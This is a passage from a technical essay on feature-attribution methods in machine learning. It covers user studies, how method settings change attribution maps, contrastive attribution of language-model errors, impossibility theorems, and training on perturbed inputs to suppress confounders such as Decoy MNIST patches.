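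They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Ratings ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, and others saw influential training examples or the results of TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to a user-defined concept, such as stripes. A control group saw only the predictions.

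| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warned | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

(The numbers are median ratings. Participants with a warning knew that the model might rely on a spurious signal.)

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants rejected the defective model only when they had both a warning and TCAV. This slightly understates how well SmoothGrad did, since its users rated the defective model one point below the normal one with or without the warning. But their median rating of 3 for the defective model means they were undecided, which would probably not keep a bad model out of a hospital. The medians are also coarse. In the control group with a warning, the defective model got a higher rating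 than the normal one.

LIME had looked much better in the wolf and husky experiment, but nearly half of the students in it had already thought of snow before they saw LIME's explanations. The 2022 experiments did not include LIME, so they don't show whether its short lists would have helped more.

### Random seeds, patch sizes and sample counts

A researcher has to choose an attribution method's settings before comparing its output with a known answer, and these settings can change the result. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured this effect on 1,735 ImageNet photos, using GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and adversarially trained versions of both.

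Unlike a plain input gradient, LIME has several settings. Its maps changed with the random seed and with the number of altered images (500 or 1,000). The number of superpixels had a much larger effect on the maps' results in an insertion test, which adds pixels to a blank image, highest-scoring first, and tracks the probability of the class. Average test scores varied 130.5 times as much with the number of superpixels as with the seed.

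That ratio exaggerates the difference for a single photo. Each average covers 1,735 photos, and averaging shrinks independent random differences by a factor of about $\sqrt{1735} \approx 42$. Averaging doesn't shrink effects of superpixel size that push most photos in the same direction. Similarly, during training, noise from the seed would largely average out over many steps, but badly chosen superpixels would give the same misleading signal every time.

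Bansal and colleagues found similar problems with a method that slides a grey square over the image and records how much the output drops. In a picture of a tennis ball 19 pixels wide, larger squares produced a highlighted region bigger than the ball. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, squares of up to 29 pixels produced a blank map, because the network still recognised the ball with a small part covered. Both maps correctly show how the network responds, but to different changes.

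When SmoothGrad averaged over more noisy copies, the ordinary ResNet's map looked more like the adversarially trained ResNet's input gradient, becoming up to 1.4 times as similar on average. A user who saw only the smoother map could easily mistake a fragile network for a robust one. Averaging integrated gradients over more runs likewise made the ordinary network's map look more like the robust network's gradient × input.

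Explanations of the adversarially trained networks were more stable, with accuracy scores that varied 2.4 times less on average across the settings that Bansal and colleagues compared. LIME's explanations did not consistently become more stable. The researchers suggest that this is because adversarial training protects a network from small changes to pixels, while LIME removes whole superpixels. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 56% of ImageNet photos correctly, compared with 76% for the ordinary one.

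A stable attribution need not be faithful. A method that always highlighted the centre of the image would produce the same map for every seed. Instability is better evidence about faithfulness, because if two seeds produce conflicting maps of the same prediction, at least one map is misleading.

### Language models in 2026

These results may not carry over to today's language models, which are transformers. Nishankar and colleagues found that a method's ranking on convolutional networks does not reliably predict its ranking on transformers.

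In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied attribution to mistakes that language models make on standard benchmarks. They mainly studied open models from the Qwen3 family, and all their models were far smaller than leading systems, with at most about 8 billion parameters. For each mistake, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led to a correct answer. They then attributed the difference between the model's scores for these two tokens to the input tokens.

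In one case, the user asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, and the model put a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls" where it could have written "and". The researchers explained the choice with AttnLRP, which starts from the difference between the scores of the comma and "and" and divides it among the parts of the network, layer by layer, back to the input. This showed that the model had given too little weight to the word "commas" in the instructions.

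Tan and colleagues found a suitable pair of tokens for only about a fifth of 926 failures. The rest included many mistakes that no single token could repair, so the method applies to a favourable minority. When they analysed 57 suitable cases more closely, the scores for the input tokens alone explained 34. On mathematics problems, many failures remained unexplained even after they traced the scores through the layers.

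"Explained" here means that people looked at the scores and saw a sensible cause, so the label measures plausibility. The label was also hard to apply consistently. Two annotators at first agreed on 47 to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and on 88% of 34 programming cases after discussing the categories.

A masking test on 60 failures comes closer to measuring faithfulness. The researchers masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another until the model no longer preferred the wrong token.

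| Method | Tokens masked, on average | Failures reversed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP, a related method | 2.0 | 100% |
| Input gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

Input gradients did clearly worse, but this may be partly because the test suits signed scores. If the gradient scores were magnitudes, as the paper's description of gradient methods suggests, they wouldn't show whether a token favours the mistake or opposes it, and masking an opposing token doesn't help. The comparison has no random ranking to show how easily these answers change when any few tokens are removed. It also leaves out LIME and integrated gradients. Yuan and colleagues likewise evaluated VTRACE with a removal test, so neither of these 2026 results was checked against a planted answer.

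Tan and colleagues also take attributions as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. When a larger model corrected a mistake, the scores of the instruction, the question and the answer so far all shifted towards the right token. But these scores divide up the model's preference for the wrong token over the right one, so their total has to shift when that preference reverses, whatever the reason for the improvement. The scores for individual parts of the prompt are more informative, since the total doesn't determine how much of the shift falls on the instruction.

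Researchers can test whether a current model uses a user's suggestion by rerunning it without the suggestion, as Zhou and colleagues did for CREDIT. If the model's answer changes, a faithful attribution should give the suggestion a high score. Prompts where the answer stays the same are just as useful, because they would reveal a method that highlights every suggestion, much as the image methods highlighted the hospital tag on networks that didn't rely on it.

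## If a feature's attribution is zero, does the model ignore it?

A model can often still use a feature after training has brought the feature's attribution to zero, although explanation penalties such as the 2017 gradient penalty and the invariance objective in VisFIS assume that it ignores the feature. A feature can also have zero attribution under one method but not another. After training with the gradient penalty on Decoy MNIST, the patch scored 0% with gradients and 32% with LIME.

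### Flat spots and cancellation

In the worked example $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, x_1) + 0.1\,x_2$, the input gradient for $x_1$ is zero at (2, 1), so a penalty on that gradient has nothing to reduce, even though setting $x_1$ to 0 would lower the output by 1. If $x_1$ is above 1 in every training example, the penalty never changes how the model uses $x_1$.

A network could in principle exploit flat spots on Decoy MNIST too. The patches in the training images have only ten shades, from 30 to 255 in steps of 25. Let $s$ be the shade, and take the function

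$$h(s) = s - \frac{25}{2\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi(s - 30)}{25}$$

$h(s)$ stays within 4 grey levels of $s$, so it reveals the digit as well as the shade does. But its slope is $1 - \cos(2\pi(s-30)/25)$, which is zero at all ten shades. If a network used the patch only through $h$, its gradient penalty would be zero on every training image. The networks in the experiments evidently learned nothing like $h$, because the penalty restored their accuracy on random shades. Such a wavy function is presumably hard to learn, but the penalty does not prevent a network from learning it.

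Integrated gradients would give both $x_1$ and the patch non-zero scores, because the scores have to add up to the change in output since the reference. However, positive and negative slopes along the path can cancel. Take

$$g(x) = a(x^2 - x)$$

at $x = 1$, with 0 as the reference. The slope rises steadily from $-a$ at the reference to $a$ at the input, so its average is zero. The integrated gradients score is therefore zero whatever $a$ is, and a penalty on it can't make $a$ smaller. Yet moving $x$ from 1 to ½ changes the output by $-a/4$.

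An input gradient penalty would work for $g$, since its slope at $x = 1$ is $a$. But both penalties are zero for the function $a\,x^2(1-x)^2$, which is zero and flat at both ends of the path and has a hump of height $a/16$ in the middle. Squaring the slope at random points on the path, as the one-sample version of expected gradients does, would detect the hump. For $g$, this penalty averages $a^2/3$.

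Whether an attribution is zero can also depend on how the image is encoded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two MNIST networks that give the same outputs for the same pictures. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their input gradients are identical, but their integrated gradients differ if the reference is all zeros. Zero means black for the first network and white for the second, so the white strokes of a digit get zero attribution only in the second. Using a black image as the reference for both networks removes the difference.

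### Adding the same function to every class score

A classifier usually computes a score $f_i(x)$ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by $e^{g(x)}$. The probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of every score changes by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything.

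Suppose two classes have scores $f_1 = x_1$ and $f_2 = 0$, so only $x_1$ affects the probabilities. Adding $5x_2$ to both scores changes the gradient of $f_1$ from (1, 0) to (1, 5), as if $x_2$ mattered most. Adding $-x_1$ instead gives scores of 0 and $-x_1$. The gradient of $f_1$ is then zero for both features, although the probabilities depend on $x_1$ exactly as before.

A penalty on the gradient of one class score would reward the network for making this change. Penalising the gradients of both class scores would help, because the difference between the scores has to remain $x_1$. The total squared penalty would then be lowest with scores of $x_1/2$ and $-x_1/2$, which halve it but can't bring it to zero.

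Ordinary training has no such reward, which may be why class scores still work fairly well for inspecting finished models. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient-based and integration-based methods located the relevant region better with class scores than with probabilities. But *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) warns that two training runs can produce models with the same outputs and the same post-softmax gradients but very different class-score gradients.

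Log-probabilities avoid the problem. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

$$\log p_i = f_i - \log\sum_j e^{f_j}, \qquad \nabla \log p_i = \nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j$$

Adding $g$ to every score adds $\nabla g$ to the first term of the gradient. It also adds $\sum_j p_j \nabla g$ to the sum. This equals $\nabla g$ because the probabilities add up to 1, so the two additions cancel. Ross and colleagues' penalty uses log-probabilities, so adding $g$ can't reduce it.

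However, their penalty sums the log-probabilities of all classes before taking the gradient, which can hide a feature's effect. Suppose three classes have probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and raising a feature changes their scores at rates of 0, 1 and −1. The log-probabilities change at the same rates, which add up to zero, so the penalty is zero even though the feature shifts probability from the third class to the second. Squaring each class's gradient separately would prevent this, but it requires one input gradient per class.

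Log-probabilities can also have misleading slopes. Srinivas and Fleuret consider adding a small, fast wave $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by as much as 10.

Srinivas and Fleuret's experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, give another reason not to assume that a model ignores pixels with low attributions. They used gradients to find the least important pixels for an ordinary ResNet, replaced those pixels and measured the network's accuracy. Gradients from a different network, trained with a penalty on the size of its gradients, identified the pixels that were unimportant to the ordinary network better than its own gradients did. Srinivas and Fleuret think that class-score gradients partly reflect what images of a class look like, and not how the network tells classes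 apart. They recommend that tests that remove pixels measure probabilities or accuracy instead of class scores.

Someone can also deliberately train a model to have misleading attributions while it performs about as well as before.

### The impossibility theorems

One could hope that a better attribution method would have no such counterexamples. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that they are unavoidable for any method with two common properties:

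- **Complete:** the scores add up to the change in output from the reference, or from the average output if there are many references.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. Input gradients and LIME don't, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

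The theorem concerns how a model behaves when feature $j$ moves by at most $\delta$ from its current value. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously within this window and that some reference values lie outside it. It also requires that, for any behaviour inside the window, the model class includes models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear outside. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

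Suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the output is flat or rising inside the window. They may use any rule, including tossing a coin. Let the rule's specificity be its lowest probability of being right over all flat models, and its sensitivity the lowest over all rising ones. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss already achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule based on the attribution can do better than guessing in the worst case. The same holds for any other pair of local behaviours.

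The proof constructs models that have the same score but behave differently. It starts with a function of one feature that behaves as desired inside the window. By completeness, the function's score equals its value at the input minus its value at the reference. The reference lies outside the window, where the function can have any slope, so some choice of slope gives any desired score. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features. The table shows four such functions for an input of 2, a reference of 0 and a window from 1.5 to 2.5.

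| Function | Inside the window | Value at 2 | Value at 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere | flat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Falls from 1 at 0 to 0.5 at 1.5, then rises with slope 1 | rising | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\min(1, x)$ | flat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rises from 0 at 0 to 0.5 at 1.5, then rises with slope 1 | rising | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A score of 0 is compatible with both behaviours, and so is a score of 1.

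This is a worst-case result, and the models that networks learn in practice might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculated how often the score and the slope would have different signs for functions of the form $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The signs differed for between 25% and 50% of the functions when the average of $x^n$ over the references was between ½ and 1. With $n = 2$ and a single reference of 0, the figure is only 15%, so the choice of reference matters a lot.

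They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used each method's attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Input gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets.

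The image results provide little evidence about confounders such as the grey patch. Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a feature and changed it by at most 10% of its range, but a patch consists of many pixels that change together.

The theorem is also about a single attribution, while a penalty applies to thousands of training examples. The second function in the table scores 0 at an input of 2 but −0.5 at an input of 1.5, so a penalty would act on it if the training data included both inputs. In a model that sums separate functions of its features, if a feature scores zero on every training example, its function has the same value on all of them, so the feature can't help the model fit the training labels. Zero input gradients don't guarantee this, as $h$ shows. Most networks combine their features in more complicated ways, so the argument for sums doesn't directly apply to them.

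### Testing by changing the feature

Several questions remain answerable despite the theorem. In a linear model, all these methods correctly describe a feature's effect. In any differentiable model, the input gradient reliably describes the effect of a sufficiently small change to the input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model on many changed inputs.

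They calculate how many runs this takes for a single feature. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, the feature varies over a range of $\delta$, and only changes in output of at least $\epsilon$ matter. A difference of that size can't appear and vanish instantly, so it has to cover part of the range. The probability that $n$ random values all miss it is

$$\left(1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

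With $L = 1$, $\delta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, 22 runs detect the feature's effect with 90% probability, and the test never gives a false positive.

The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied independently. In one example, ten pixels require about 20,000 runs. But many confounders have only a few properties worth changing. For instance, one could try all 256 shades of the Decoy MNIST patch on an image and see whether any changes the prediction.

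### Training on changed inputs

The same changes can be part of training. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, keep the annotation mask $A$ but use it to decide which features to alter:

$$L = \sum_n \ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \sum_n \max_{|\epsilon_d| \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon \odot A_n), y_n\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual loss, $\epsilon$ is a change of at most $\kappa$ to each feature, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the second term. That term works like adversarial training, except that multiplying elementwise by the mask restricts the changes to the marked features.

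Nobody can find the most harmful change exactly for a large network, so Heo and colleagues compare three substitutes:

- **Random noise:** average the loss over random changes.
- **Worst-case search:** change the marked features in seven small steps, each in a direction that raises the loss.
- **Interval bounds:** calculate, layer by layer, the range of values each unit could take, then train on the lowest possible score for the right class and the highest possible scores for the others.

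They object that the gradient penalty makes a model flat only at the training examples. How far the flatness extends depends on how smooth the model is. They show this with points in a plane, where only the horizontal position should matter. With the gradient penalty, a small network's decision boundary was vertical near every training point but curved in between. Strong weight decay straightened it, but smoothing a model this much can reduce accuracy. Training with interval bounds gave a nearly vertical boundary without weight decay.

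They support this with two theorems about Gaussian processes, which are statistical models of smooth functions. When the gradients are zero at the training points, the irrelevant feature's remaining effect depends on how rough the function is allowed to be. When the model is trained on changed inputs, the effect also shrinks as training covers more of the feature's range. The proof of the first theorem relies on crude approximations, so the example in the plane is probably better evidence.

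Training on changed inputs can also work poorly when there are many irrelevant features. Suppose $D$ irrelevant features all equal the label exactly, and one relevant feature equals the label plus noise with variance $1/K$. Training a linear model with independent random noise of variance 1 on the irrelevant features gives the relevant feature a weight of $K/(D+K)$. With $K = 10$, the weight is ½ when $D = 10$, but only 0.025 when $D = 392$, half the pixels of an MNIST image. The model can still predict the label from the irrelevant features because averaging many noisy copies of the label removes most of the noise. Noise that changed all the irrelevant features together, such as a new shade for the whole patch, would not average out.

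Heo and colleagues made a harder version of Decoy MNIST to test the methods, because every method had done equally well on an earlier version. The decoy takes up half the image and randomly swaps places with the digit. In the test images, the decoy indicates a wrong digit. The other datasets are photos of healthy and diseased plant leaves, with the background masked, and the skin lesion photos with coloured patches. The table gives percentage accuracy over three runs. "Worst" is the accuracy for the group on which the network did worst, such as one digit or the benign lesions without patches.

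| Training | Decoy MNIST, average | Decoy MNIST, worst | Leaves, worst | Skin lesions, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1 | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Integrated gradients penalty | 26.7 | 17.6 | – | – |
| Random noise | 29.5 | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Worst-case search | 67.6 | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 68.1 | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
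| Worst-case search and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

On Decoy MNIST, training on changed inputs worked about as well as the gradient penalty, and combining the two nearly solved the task. The integrated gradients penalty did badly, so its theoretical advantage over input gradients did not help.

The networks' gradients may explain why the combination works. After training with the gradient penalty, the typical gradient on the decoy was only 0.0023, compared with 6.7 after training with interval bounds. But the penalty had also shrunk the gradient on the digit, and the decoy's gradient was still 26% as large as the digit's, compared with 5% with interval bounds. A feature with a nearly zero attribution can therefore still matter a good deal relative to the others.

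The gains on the skin lesions are less clear. Compared with ordinary training, worst-case search with the gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without patches from 55.9% to 69.6%, but lowered it on malignant lesions from 79.6% to 70.4%. Part of the improvement may come from classifying more lesions as benign.

Heo and colleagues also tested the networks with the patches filled in with their average colour, so that they looked more like skin. Accuracy on these benign lesions fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for networks trained with worst-case search, from 98.5% to 81.6% for those trained with interval bounds, and from 99.6% to 82.5% for those trained with interval bounds and the gradient penalty. These figures varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that the networks still used the patch. Training against small changes to individual pixels evidently does not prepare a network for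 the removal of a whole patch.

The size of the allowed changes matters for the same reason. On Decoy MNIST, combining worst-case search with the gradient penalty reached 96.9% when each pixel could change by up to 3 units, but only 58.5% when the limit was 0.1. Heo and colleagues chose such settings using validation images in which the decoy indicated the wrong digit. Such images are seldom available for a real confounder.

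Training on changed inputs also takes longer. On the skin lesion photos, worst-case search took 4.9 times as long as ordinary training, or 7.0 times with the gradient penalty added. Interval bounds took 2.2 times as long, about the same as the gradient penalty alone, but they work poorly for large networks. Heo and colleagues did not test any of the methods with incomplete masks.

### Ranking methods by lost accuracy

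Anyone who still wants to penalise attributions needs an attribution method for which the network can't easily avoid the penalty while still using the feature. Quintin Pope proposes a test that could help find one. It penalises the attributions of every useful feature and ranks attribution methods by how much accuracy the network loses, with larger losses ranking higher.

Ross and colleagues came close to running this test on Toy Colors. When they penalised the gradients of both the corners and the top-middle pixels, their third model did no better than guessing. This fits with input gradients being faithful, but the penalty was extremely strong, which could stop a network from learning anything even if the attributions were unfaithful.

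Pope's test would need a control to catch useless methods that rank well. For example, a method could give every feature the same score, equal to the total size of the network's weights. Penalising that score would shrink the weights until the network failed, so the method would rank near the top. As a control, the experimenter could apply the same penalty to features that don't matter, such as the other 18 pixels in Toy Colors. With a good method, this should barely change accuracy.

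Accuracy could also mislead in the other direction, by making even a faithful method fail the test. Dividing every class score by 1,000 also divides the scores' input gradients and integrated gradients by 1,000, but it changes no prediction. A network could therefore shrink its attributions almost to zero without losing any accuracy. Ranking methods by the rise in cross-entropy would avoid this problem, because with ten classes and scores that small, the probabilities are all close to 0.1 and the cross-entropy is about 2.3, the same as for guessing.
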